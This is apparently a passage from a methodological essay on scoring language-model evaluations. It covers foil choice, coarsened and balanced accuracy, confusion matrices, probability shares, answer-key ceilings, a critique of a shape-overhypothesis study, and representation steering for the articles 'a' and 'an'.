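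*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and putting the standard error in brackets beneath each score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formula tends to make error bars too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. With 190 answers and a score near 50 per cent, as here, however, an exact calculation gives almost the same range as the formula.

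The standard error formula fails badly when a class is small or a score is near 0 or 100 per cent. If a model gets all 20 hollow nouns right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true accuracy of 86 per cent would get all 20 right about one time in twenty. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If many nouns share a sentence frame, the model may get them right or wrong together, and the formula then understates the uncertainty in a score based on 190 answers.

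### Choosing the foil

A two-way test compares the right answer with a single foil, $f_i$:

$$A_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[P(y_i) > P(f_i)]$$

The result depends heavily on where the foil comes from. Suppose the two-group model ranks both endings of the right group above the other two for 95 per cent of nouns and below them for the rest. Within a group, the order is a coin toss. We can compare it with a *patchy model*, which knows the exact shape of 60 per cent of the nouns and ranks the endings at random for the others:

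| Source of the foil | Two-group model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| the other group | 95% | 80% |
| the same group | 50% | 80% |
| any of the three wrong endings, at random | 80% | 80% |

With random foils, both models score 80 per cent, even though K-way accuracy is 70 per cent for the patchy model and 47.5 per cent for the two-group model. The two-group model faces a foil from the correct answer's group a third of the time. It scores 50 per cent on those trials and 95 per cent on the rest, which averages to 80 per cent. The patchy model knows the answer to 60 per cent of the items and guesses correctly on half of the remaining 40 per cent, whatever the foil.

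If the foil comes from the other group, the two-group model's score is the same as its coarsened accuracy. A foil from the same group tests the finer distinction directly. It is best to report both scores, because the two-group model and a model that knows nothing about shape both score 50 per cent against foils from the same group, so that score alone doesn't show whether a model has learned the groups.

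Some tests already guard against this. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* compares one shape word with another on new nouns, so a model can't succeed merely by knowing that a shape word comes next. *MastermindEval* (2025), a reasoning test in which models must work out a hidden code, has two multiple-choice versions. In the first, the wrong options are random codes, and in the second, they differ from the right code by a single symbol. A model that has worked out most of the code could do well on the first version but still lack the symbol it needs for the second.

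Pairs of sentences that differ in the property allow another choice of score. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) tested models on sentences like *Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful*. Replacing *successful* with *available* changes who *he* refers to, from Paul to George. Their strict score requires the model to prefer the right person in both sentences. Their weak score only requires the new word to shift the model's preference towards George, even if the model favours Paul both times.

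On the same 200 pairs, the largest version of ALBERT, an early open model, scored 31.5 per cent on the strict measure and 81.5 per cent on the weak one. A model that ignores the changed word scores zero on the strict measure and 50 per cent on the weak one, while a model that guesses separately on each sentence would score 25 per cent on the strict measure. The smallest BERT model tested scored only 11 per cent on the strict measure, which suggests that it usually chose the same person in both sentences. The weak score can detect a small influence from the changed word, but a model can pass it without answering both sentences correctly.

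### Uneven numbers of each answer

The 50 per cent standard assumes equal numbers of each shape. Suppose instead that the test has 110 flat nouns, 50 long ones, 20 round ones and 20 hollow ones. Suppose also that the two-group model always answers *-ka* for flat or long nouns and *-to* for round or hollow ones:

| Model | K-way accuracy | Coarsened accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
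| constant | 55% | 80% | 25% |
| two-group | 65% | 100% | 50% |
| four-shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The constant model reaches 80 per cent coarsened accuracy by answering *-ka* every time. The two-group model has a within-group accuracy of 65 per cent, which is over four standard errors above 50, but it still can't tell flat from long. *Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage by computing the score for each right answer separately and then averaging:

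$$A_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{items of class } k \text{ answered correctly}}{\text{items of class } k}$$

The two-group model gets every flat and round noun right and every long and hollow noun wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent.

Balanced accuracy becomes noisy when some classes are very small. The nouns in *MORFES*, the test of Greek inflection, fall into 14 classes. The largest has 17 nouns, and three have only one. If the task were to name a noun's class, always naming the largest would score 17 per cent, against 7 per cent for random guessing. Balanced accuracy would remove this advantage, but the noun in a one-noun class would then count as much as all 17 in the largest. Researchers who invent their own nouns can avoid the problem by making the same number for each class.

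A coarse question can also look easier than it is when one answer is correct more often than the others. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on identifying organisms in photographs. The models averaged 72.5 per cent for phylum and 54.5 per cent for class, the next level down. But half the photographs showed chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so a model could score 50 per cent by always answering *Chordata*, and three of the models scored lower than that.

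To correct for this, Rayeed and colleagues subtract the best score a model could get without looking at the picture, $\phi$, from the actual score, *S*, and divide by the room left for improvement:

$$\frac{S - \phi}{1 - \phi}$$

The corrected scores are 45 per cent for phylum and 49 per cent for class, where always giving the most common class would score only 10 per cent. The models therefore no longer do better on phylum, the coarser question.

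### Looking at the wrong answers

Even K-way, coarsened and within-group accuracy together can miss an important difference. A *confusion matrix* counts how often the model gives each answer for each right answer. Here is one for the two-group model on the 200 nouns, with 50 of each shape:

| Right ending | *-ka* | *-mi* | *-to* | *-su* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-ka* | 24 | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| *-mi* | 24 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
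| *-to* | 1 | 1 | 23 | 25 |
| *-su* | 1 | 2 | 23 | 24 |

Here is another, for a model that has learned all four shapes but swaps the endings for round and hollow things:

| Right ending | *-ka* | *-mi* | *-to* | *-su* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-ka* | 47 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| *-mi* | 0 | 48 | 1 | 1 |
| *-to* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 48 |
| *-su* | 1 | 2 | 47 | 0 |

Both models get 95 nouns exactly right and 190 in the right group, so all three scores and balanced accuracy are identical. The confusion matrices show that one model can't distinguish the shapes within a group, while the other distinguishes them almost perfectly but applies the wrong rule to half of them.

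A score well below chance is a sign of this kind of error. Rayeed and colleagues computed a within-group score by taking the items on which a model had named the correct part of a bird's body and checking whether it had also named the correct side. Of the 18 models, 17 scored at or below chance, 9 of them significantly below. A model with no information about the side should score near chance, so these nine probably had some information and used it wrongly. For example, they may have labelled the viewer's left as the bird's left.

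Wrong answers also contain information about a model's general ability. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) estimated language models' ability using only the wrong options they chose on multiple-choice tests, and the estimates were still good. A confusion matrix keeps this information that a score recording only right or wrong discards.

### One wrong answer or all of them

A comparison with one foil can also mislead when a question has many possible wrong answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives half its probability to the correct solution. If the wrong solution can take *n* forms and the model can't predict which, each form gets 0.5/*n*. The correct solution then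 scores higher than any single wrong one whenever *n* is 2 or more, even though the model has no preference for correct solutions.

Krestnikov's remedy is to compare the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that matches the training frequencies scores exactly 50 per cent on this measure, however many wrong forms there are. In one experiment, Krestnikov varied the number of false rules that produced the wrong solutions. Pair accuracy, the share of problems on which the correct solution beats one wrong solution, changed very differently from the share of probability:

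| Number of false rules | Pair accuracy | Share for the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy by 32 points but left the share almost unchanged. The first version of the paper used this increase in accuracy as its main argument that models favour the truth when errors are harder to compress. Krestnikov withdrew the argument after measuring the share. The later fall in the share is less informative because adding up more wrong solutions also picks up more stray probability, so the safe conclusion is that the share did not rise.

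These models had only 3.5 million parameters. In models with 86 million, trained on problems with random errors, the correct solution did have an advantage, with a share of 59.0 per cent. Pair accuracy was 87.4 per cent, about four times as far above 50 per cent.

The share's chance level changes with the training data. Krestnikov also trained models on one, two or four random wrong solutions for each correct one. A model that only matched these frequencies would have shares of 50, 33.3 and 20 per cent, while the actual shares were 56.3, 44.9 and 36.1 per cent. The share fell as the proportion of wrong solutions rose, but its margin over frequency matching grew from about 6 points to 16. Krestnikov concludes only that the preference for correct solutions didn't shrink.

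The same calculation works for the four endings. For a flat noun, the researcher can divide the probability of *-ka* by the total for all four endings, or by the total for *-ka* and *-mi* alone. The second ratio is a graded form of within-group accuracy, and it works even when the model's top answer is in the wrong group. Unlike counting top answers, it also distinguishes a near tie from a confident mistake.

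### Comparing probabilities and generating text

All these calculations cover only a fixed list of answers and leave out everything else the model might write, so the researcher should also report the total probability of the listed answers.

Synonyms cause a related problem. Holtzman, West and colleagues point out in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that a model may split its probability between two ways of giving the same answer, such as *computer* and *PC*. If only *computer* is on the list, it may lose to a wrong option even though the two wordings together have more probability. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this can't happen if the gap between the top two options is larger than all the probability outside the list, because adding that probability to the runner-up would not change the winner. This condition is met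 with 50 per cent on one option, 20 on the next and 20 outside the list, but not in the earlier example, with 2 per cent on the right answer, 1 on the foil and 97 elsewhere.

Holtzman and colleagues propose adjusting each option's score for how likely that option already is in that kind of task. For the pelm, the researcher could divide the probability of *-ka* after the sentence about the door by its probability after a sentence that gives no hint about shape. This removes the effect of a general preference for *-ka*, which would help to expose the constant model. However, the adjusted score measures whether the sentence about the door makes *-ka* more likely, and a model can pass that test but still be more likely to write something else.

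Differences in answer length can also distort the score, because adding a token can lower an answer's total probability but never raise it. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of multiple-choice maths questions, therefore averages the log-probability over the tokens in each option. Krestnikov instead calculates the share from the total log-probability, because a few easily predicted tokens in a long answer can raise the average. He then checks the result on problems whose solutions all have the same length.

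That check mattered when the errors followed one consistent false rule. The correct solutions' share was 43.5 to 48.8 per cent, depending on model size, which looks like a slight preference for the false rule. But the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and with equal lengths the share rose to between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to give every answer the same number of tokens, as Sobotka and colleagues did with their invented adverbs.

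Free generation requires more than recognising the right answer in a list. Rayeed and colleagues asked models for the common names of organisms in the same photographs, both with four options and with none. The models averaged 64.5 per cent with options and 3.9 per cent without. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* ranks options by probability for open models but has closed models write their answers, because their developers don't release the probabilities. A difference in score between an open and a closed model may therefore come partly from the scoring method.

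Listed options can also give the answer away. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often choose the right answer on popular multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. When models wrote their own answers and another model compared these with a reference, the rankings of several models changed significantly. A researcher can run a similar check on the invented-noun test by removing the sentence that describes the pelm. If the model still picks *-ka* more often than chance, something other than the described shape is helping it.

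Scoring generated answers can still hide a failure, however. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent and spreads the other 70 per cent evenly over ten wrong ones, software that always picks the most probable token will produce the right answer every time. Krestnikov makes the same point about his own generation test, in which the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8 per cent of the problems.

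### The right kind of word

A model may generate the right kind of word but not the right word. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, every model passed the two-way test on the nouns it had trained on. Yet in most training runs the model never generated the correct shape word, although it produced some shape word about 65 per cent of the time. Scoring each ability separately reveals such cases.

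Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, built an experiment around this separation. They trained small transformers on sequences of 50 tokens, most of them filler. Each sequence also contained a fact, a pair of tokens that always went together, like a country and its capital. They used 100 facts and ten templates. The templates determined where the pair went, how the filler behaved, or both. Each model received the first half of a sequence, including one member of the pair, and had to complete the second half.

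Their *position accuracy* measures whether the model puts a fact token in the right slot and filler everywhere else:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\text{fact token in the right slot}] + \text{share of other slots with filler}\Big)$$

Any of the 200 fact tokens counts, so this score treats them all as the same answer, much as coarsened accuracy does. *Factual accuracy* is 1 if the correct partner is the only fact token in the completion, and 0 otherwise.

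The models that Behnia and colleagues trained generally learned where to put a fact before they learned which fact to put there. The researchers also varied how many templates each fact appeared in. On combinations of fact and template from training, position accuracy improved at nearly the same rate however many templates they used, but factual accuracy took longer to improve when facts appeared in more templates. Someone who measured only position would have concluded that variety had no effect on the speed of learning.

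Variety had the opposite effect on new combinations. When each fact had appeared in only one or two templates, and the templates put facts in different places, factual accuracy on new combinations stayed poor even after much more training, though it was nearly perfect on familiar ones. Position accuracy on new combinations also improved slowly or not at all in these runs.

Position accuracy can be lower than factual accuracy, so it is not quite a coarsened version of it. A model that writes the correct partner in the wrong slot gets full marks for the fact but only about 48 per cent for position. A coarser score is guaranteed to be at least as high as the finer one only if every exactly right answer also counts as belonging to the right group. Position accuracy also gives 50 per cent to a model that writes only filler and places no facts.

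### Finding out which answers a model merges

So far the researcher has chosen the groups, but a model may have learned a different grouping from the one in the scoring script. There are 15 ways to group four endings, including keeping them all separate and merging them all. A confusion matrix can reveal a different grouping unless the task gives the same right answer to the situations that the model groups differently.

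Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, study this case in models trained on the board game Othello. The models learned from lists of moves, without seeing the board, and over 99 per cent of their top predictions were legal moves. Legal-move accuracy is in effect a coarsened score for how well the models keep track of the board, because two different boards can allow the same moves. A model could merge those boards and still predict only legal moves.

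To find out what the models merge, Vafa and colleagues assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, and train each model further on 100 labelled examples. They then check how it labels other move sequences, and repeat the procedure with 100 different sets of labels. The model should always give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board, while its labels for two sequences that lead to different boards should be unrelated across the repetitions.

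Write $\phi(x)$ for the board after sequence *x*, and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for the label that the model gives it after training on the set *D*. The two measures, before rescaling, are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is high if the model treats the same board consistently, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes between different boards. Both are needed, because a model that gives every sequence the same label has a perfect R-IB. After rescaling, 1 is perfect on both measures and 0 is uninformative.

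The Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.703 and a D-IB of 0.624. Vafa and colleagues split the pairs of different boards by whether they allowed the same moves. D-IB was 0.625 for boards with different legal moves but only 0.458 for boards with the same ones. The gap was statistically significant in all five types of model they tested. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board instead, it often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves. The models seem to have learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, but to have lost many of the other differences between boards.

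Learning to predict moves may even have made the transformer worse at telling boards apart. A transformer that learned only from the small labelled sets, without first training on Othello games, had about the same R-IB (0.708) but a much higher D-IB (0.843). Training on games also lowered D-IB in the other four types of model, but it raised their R-IB, meaning they labelled the same board more consistently.

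A researcher could run the same experiment on the invented nouns by giving each shape an arbitrary new label, teaching the model the labels of a few nouns, and checking whether it confuses flat things with long ones. This would show which shapes the model merges when it learns something new. It might merge different shapes when it chooses an ending, because it may store distinctions it doesn't use for endings.

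## When a low K-way score does not show that the property is ignored

In the test with four endings, someone slides a pelm under a door, and the researcher expects *-ka*, the ending for flat things. But a curtain rod would also fit under a door. If a pelm could just as easily be long, the sentence doesn't favour *-ka* over *-mi*, the ending for long things, even for a model that follows shape perfectly. Over many sentences like this one, that model would get about half of its within-group choices right, and so would the two-group model.

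### What makes a failure count

A low K-way score is good evidence that a model ignores the property only if four conditions hold:

- The property fixes a single answer, and the answer key has it right.
- The model received information that determines the property of this item.
- The model is able to produce every answer on the list.
- Competent people, or an ideal learner with the same evidence, would get the items right.

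Missing information puts a ceiling on the score. If an item leaves several answers open, even the best model can only choose the most probable one, so its expected K-way accuracy is

$$A_K^{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_y P(y \mid \text{information about item } i)$$

If the sentence about the door makes a pelm 60 per cent likely to be flat and 40 per cent likely to be long, the ceiling for such sentences is 60 per cent. If an item contains no information about the property and all *K* answers are equally common, the ceiling is 1/*K*, which is also the expected score from blind guessing. On a test made up of such items, a perfect model and an ignorant one get the same score on average.

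A model may also have the information but be unable to produce the answer, especially when the answer is itself a new token. *To See the Unseen* (2026) describes one cause of this. A model scores each token by comparing the hidden state with an output vector for that token, $W_i$. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights. Once the model fits its training data well, it gives tokens that never appeared there almost no probability, so the penalty is nearly the only thing that still affects the difference between two of them. If η is the size of a training step and λ the strength of the penalty, each step changes the difference roughly as follows:

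$$W_i - W_j \;\longrightarrow\; (1 - \eta\lambda)(W_i - W_j)$$

If ηλ is 0.0001, the difference shrinks to 37 per cent of its original size in 10,000 steps. As it shrinks, the model gives unseen tokens increasingly similar scores, and it may fail to copy a new word from the prompt even when the task is only to copy it.

One way to check for this is to let the model continue a sentence freely. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) mostly compares the probabilities of two newly learned tokens, a singular *wug* and a plural *wugs*, but it also reports a model's free continuations. After *There is one wug on the left and two small*, the model wrote *wugs*, and when *one* replaced *two*, it wrote *wug*. After *Then I drew four more*, it ended the sentence. A strict score would count that as a miss, although the sentence is good English.

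Testing people helps check the other three conditions. If people who know the rule also fail, the items probably don't determine the answer, or the key is wrong.

### Cacioli's test of the shape rule

Children learn that balls are round and, more generally, that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of second-order generalisation an *overhypothesis*. Cacioli's study of exemplar retrieval tested whether small language models form overhypotheses from text alone.

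Cacioli generated artificial text in which shape was the feature that stayed constant within each category of thing. Eight versions of the text controlled for alternative explanations, and one of them scrambled the features. Cacioli trained transformers of three sizes, from 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, five times on each version. This gave 120 runs, all registered in advance, and each model then took a test of 1,040 items. The main results were:

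| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Trained nouns, right shape word against a foil | 100% |
| Trained nouns, some shape word in free generation | about 65% in most runs |
| Trained nouns, right shape word in free generation | 0% in most runs |
| New nouns, right shape word against a foil | 50–52% |

Cacioli concludes that a model trained to predict the next word under these conditions memorises examples but doesn't form an overhypothesis. Training on a quarter, a half or all of the text made no difference to the result for new nouns, and neither did the size of the model. Of 84 comparisons between versions of the text, two were significant before correction for multiple testing and none afterwards. An equivalence test, which checks whether a score is close enough to chance to count as chance, placed 22 of the 24 combinations of text and model size within 10 points of 50 per cent. Cacioli therefore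 argues that too little data, too small a model or a flaw in the text can't easily explain the failure.

### What a learner with the overhypothesis would score

A simpler explanation is that the items had no answer a model could work out. The new nouns never appeared in training, and Cacioli describes the main test as zero-shot, meaning the model sees no examples before answering, so the model has no information about what shape a *zull* is. The answer key assigns it one, but knowing that all zulls share a shape doesn't help identify that shape.

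*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) illustrates this with Goodman's example of bags of marbles. If every bag so far has contained only black marbles or only white ones, someone who draws one black marble from a new bag will expect the rest to be black. Before that draw, they can predict the colour only from how common black bags are.

In the mathematical version, each bag has its own proportions of colours, which come from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way to describe uncertainty about proportions). Its parameter β gives the average proportions over all bags, and α is small if each bag is nearly uniform. For given values of α and β, the probability that the next marble has colour *k*, after *n* draws from a new bag of which $n_k$ had that colour, is

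$$P(k) = \frac{\alpha\beta_k + n_k}{\alpha + n}$$

We can apply this to a new noun by treating the noun as a bag and shapes as colours. Cacioli's text had ten shapes, so let each β be 0.1. Here is the probability that the next zull is round, before any example and after one round one:

| Learner | No example | One round example |
|---|---|---|
| has learned that nouns have uniform shapes (α = 0.1) | 10% | 92% |
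| expects shapes to vary within a noun (α = 10) | 10% | 18% |

With no example, α cancels and only β remains, so the two learners give identical answers. Both score 50 per cent when the foil is an equally common shape. Cacioli's models scored the same. More text or a larger model could not have raised the score, so its stability over 120 runs doesn't add to the evidence against an overhypothesis. The equivalence test shows that the score was at chance, but a learner with the overhypothesis would also score at chance.

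Cacioli also specified an ideal observer of this Dirichlet kind, which can show whether the training text contains enough evidence for the overhypothesis. This is worth checking because some training sets don't. Kemp and colleagues found that 64 marbles from uniform bags give the best evidence of uniformity when two come from each of 32 bags. One marble from each of 64 bags gives no evidence, because no bag has two marbles to compare. But even with enough evidence for the overhypothesis, the ideal observer can't answer the test items without seeing one zull.

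Without an example of an unfamiliar noun, a learner with the overhypothesis could still show that it expects a shape word to matter more than a colour word. The score for this would merge all ten shape words and take the foil from the colours. The sentence frame would have to allow either kind of word, because otherwise a model could pass by learning which slot takes a shape word.

Cacioli's feature-swap test, which separates the contribution of the frame from that of the noun, suggests that this is a real danger. The models scored 98 to 100 per cent with the frame, but only 14 to 24 per cent with the noun alone. Cacioli mainly interprets this as the models matching sentence templates to kinds of feature, instead of using the noun to identify the kind of thing it names and then the feature. Cacioli adds that the very regular sentences may have encouraged this shortcut, and that models trained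 on more varied text might fail in another way or not at all. Relying on the frame is also sensible when a noun never appeared in training, since the model has no other information to use.

The models had learned which shape went with each trained noun, so their score of zero in free generation needs a different explanation. They preferred the right shape word to the foil every time, and a probe identified the right shape out of ten from the hidden state with 99.2 per cent accuracy. Guessing among the shapes doesn't explain the zero either. If the models had given one of the ten shape words at random in 65 per cent of answers, about 6.5 per cent of answers would have been right.

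For another group of items, the right answer depended on the texture of a substance instead of the shape of an object, and the models got between 0 and 13 per cent of these right. Cacioli reports that the models had no representation of texture. Without one, they had no basis for choosing the right answer, so their low score is poor evidence about whether they distinguish objects from substances.

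### Giving the model one example

Cacioli also tried a fairer version of the test, with a sentence about a zull, *A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing*, placed before the question. The average rank of the right shape word improved from 5.65 to 4.28. If the ranking covers the ten shape words, a random order would average 5.5, so the models started at about chance and improved a little. A learner with the overhypothesis would have ranked the shape word from the example first. This is stronger evidence against the models than the main result, but it tests whether they can apply the overhypothesis to an example in the prompt, and their training may have given them little practice at that.

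Cacioli added a control in which the sentence described a zull but the question was about a different new noun. The right word's rank improved almost as much, to 4.33. Cacioli concludes that the example made certain words more likely in that kind of sentence and taught the models nothing about zulls in particular.

However, the models represented the new nouns almost identically. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. In the sixth layer, the hidden states of different new nouns had an average similarity of about 0.999, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. When Cacioli gave the new nouns the embeddings of trained ones, the average fell to 0.735, so the untrained embeddings were the cause. If a model represents two nouns almost identically, an example of one will affect its answer about the other, whether or not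 it has the overhypothesis. The control therefore can't show that the models failed to link a shape to a noun.

Cacioli acknowledges that even a model with the right generalisation couldn't have applied it to nouns like these, and treats this as a second cause of the failure. More accurately, it is a reason the test could not have detected success.

Making the new nouns distinct would solve only part of the problem. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (2020) gave its invented words random embeddings that training never updated, and placed them in sentences built from familiar grammatical words. It also checked that accuracy didn't depend on how close an invented word's embedding was to those of trained words. This approach is sound if the familiar words determine the answer, but in Cacioli's test the prompt would still have to supply the noun's shape.

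Experiments with children show them the new object, so they can see its shape. Kemp and colleagues describe a study by Smith and colleagues in which 17-month-olds learned names for four kinds of object, each with its own shape. The children then saw a new object with a new name and had to choose which of three others shared that name. One matched the object in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The children chose the shape match 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent in a second experiment, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

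Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, gave small networks a similar test. Each object was a pattern of 60 binary digits, 20 each for shape, colour and texture. The networks learned to name objects by shape. For a new object with a new shape, colour and texture, the researchers checked which of the three candidates produced the most similar activity in the network's hidden layer. This was the shape match 35 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent after training on three examples of each of four categories.

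Feinman and Lake's result shows that a test can detect this kind of generalisation in a simple network if each item includes an example of the new category. It doesn't show that Cacioli's models could have succeeded, because Feinman and Lake's networks received shape as a separate block of input, which makes the task much easier than learning from text.

### When experts can't agree on the answer

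In Cacioli's test, the items contained no information about the right answer. More often, an item rules out some answers but leaves more than one possible. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* examines this problem with WordNet, a dictionary database that divides many words into very fine senses. For example, it has separate senses of *say* for expressing something in words, uttering it aloud and declaring it as an opinion. One test sentence quotes a scientist without revealing whether he spoke or wrote the words. Three professional lexicographers disagreed about the sense, and one pointed out that there was no proof the scientist had said it aloud.

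The lexicographers independently reviewed 363 difficult items like this. All three chose the same fine sense for only 35.5 per cent of them. The researchers then grouped the senses into broader concepts and rescored the same choices, which raised three-way agreement to 63.1 per cent. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.537 to 0.740. Fewer options make agreement by chance more likely, but kappa still rose from 0.43 to 0.60 under a stricter correction for the number of options for each word.

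The accuracy of language models rose in the same way. The researchers scored three leading models on the 307 items for which at least two lexicographers had agreed on a sense:

| Model | Fine senses | Coarse senses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.8% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.1% | 87.3% |

Some of this increase was inevitable, since merging answers can't lower a score. To find out how much, the researchers merged senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same. Random merging raised accuracy by 9 to 10 points on average, while the real groups raised it by 19 to 22. The real groups must therefore have merged many of the senses that the models confused.

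The researchers' employer had developed the coarse groups for a learner's dictionary, so the choice of groups could have favoured the models. But three public groupings also raised average accuracy on these items, from 66 per cent to between 78 and 81 per cent. These results strongly support using a coarse score here, because the lexicographers, who had the same sentences and list of senses as the models, often couldn't agree on the finer distinctions either.

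An answer key can also be wrong when the sentence does settle the answer. The researchers corrected 211 labels in the full test of 4,861 items, which already included another team's earlier corrections. The same GPT-5.5 answers scored 85.4 per cent against the original labels and 95.6 per cent against the latest ones. The researchers had used GPT-5.5 to select labels for review, which could have favoured it, but the other two models gained nearly as much. Accuracy was much lower on the reviewed items than on the full test because the researchers reviewed an item only if at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with its existing label.

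Disagreement among experts doesn't account for all the models' errors on the fine senses. Across the 307 items, the average kappa between a model and a lexicographer was about 0.55, significantly below the 0.60 between two lexicographers. With the coarse senses, the figures were 0.81 and 0.80, and the difference was not significant. The lexicographers could therefore draw some fine distinctions more consistently than the models, which can't be seen from the coarse score.

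For example, in the phrase *negotiation text*, all three lexicographers took *negotiation* to mean the activity of negotiating, while all three models chose the sense "a discussion intended to produce an agreement". Both senses belong to the same coarse group, so the models' answer counts as correct under the coarse score even though the lexicographers all considered it wrong.

A better approach is to keep the fine score for items on which experts agree and use the coarse score for the rest. In the word-sense test, the lexicographers agreed unanimously on the fine sense for 124 of the 307 items. For the invented language, a researcher could teach people the four endings and give them the same sentences as the model. If people split between *-ka* and *-mi* for the pelm under the door, the researcher should decide, before looking at the model's answers, whether to accept both endings for that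 sentence or rewrite it.

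## Changing the property inside a new item's representation

When a sentence doesn't say whether a pelm is flat or long, a researcher can rewrite the sentence or set the shape in the model's representation of *pelm*. Editing the representation also avoids a problem with swapping words, since two real words always differ in more than one way. *Apple* and *banana* begin with different sounds, but they also differ in first letter, length, frequency and meaning, any of which could affect the choice between *a* and *an*. If the property corresponds to one direction in the model's vectors, a researcher can change a word's vector along that direction alone.

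### Setting one component

The researcher estimates the direction from items whose property they already know. For example, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) takes the average hidden state of texts that express some quality, such as joy, and subtracts the average for texts that don't. The researcher can also train a linear classifier to predict the property and use its weights as the direction. Dividing either result by its length gives a vector *d* of length 1.

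For a new item with vector *h*, the dot product *h* · *d* measures how far *h* extends along *d*. The researcher removes that component and adds back a chosen amount α, the dose:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d + \alpha d$$

They then run the model with *h*′ in place of *h* and record the answer.

Here is an example in two dimensions. Let *d* = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that words beginning with a consonant sound average 2 along *d*, while words beginning with a vowel sound average 4. A new word has *h* = (2, 1), so

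$$h \cdot d = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$$

which is typical of a consonant. Removing this component leaves (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Adding back 4*d* gives (0.8, −0.6) + (2.4, 3.2) = (3.2, 2.6). The edited vector now has a component of 4 along *d*, like a typical word with an initial vowel. At right angles to *d*, both the old and the new vector have a component of 1, so nothing else has changed.

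The formula above moves every item to α along *d*. Many experiments leave out the removal and only add α*d* to every item, so items that began at different points along *d* also end at different points, which makes their answers harder to compare.

### Invented tokens for *a* and *an*

Kim and Lee used this method on three models of one to three billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To label words, they scanned up to 500,000 Wikipedia documents for tokens that came directly after *a* or *an*. They kept a token if it occurred there at least 30 times and followed the same article at least 95 per cent of the time.

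To keep the classifier from relying on spelling, Kim and Lee trained it only on words whose spelling and article agree, such as *apple* and *banana*, which gave them 8,900 to 9,900 tokens per model. They tested it on exceptions such as *hour* and *university*. A classifier that relied on the first letter would get every exception wrong, but theirs got 41 of 41 right in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma.

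They also checked for a second direction that encodes the same distinction, because an edit along *d* alone would then leave a token with conflicting information about its sound. After they removed *d* from every embedding, a new classifier did worse than classifiers trained on randomly shuffled labels. A small neural network, which can detect patterns that a linear classifier misses, was also close to chance.

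Kim and Lee made the invented tokens by drawing 500 vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings of ordinary words. In Llama, these vectors were about as far from the average embedding as real words are, but their average cosine similarity to the nearest real token was 0.23, compared with 0.68 for real words. The invented tokens were therefore not near-copies of existing words, but they were more isolated than real words usually are.

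Each invented token received 30 different doses, ranging from −0.5 to 1.5 on a scale where 0 is the average for words that start with a consonant sound and 1 is the average for words that start with a vowel sound. The model had to translate into English a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___", with the invented token in the gap, and the translation already began with *I saw*. The Chinese sentence doesn't show whether the English article should be *a* or *an*.

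The dose strongly affected the choice of article in all three models. At doses near 0, almost all of the 500 tokens led the model to choose *a*, and near 1, most led it to choose *an*. The preference for *an* at 1 was weaker than the preference for *a* at 0. Kim and Lee link this to English, where *a* is far more common than *an* because most words begin with a consonant sound.

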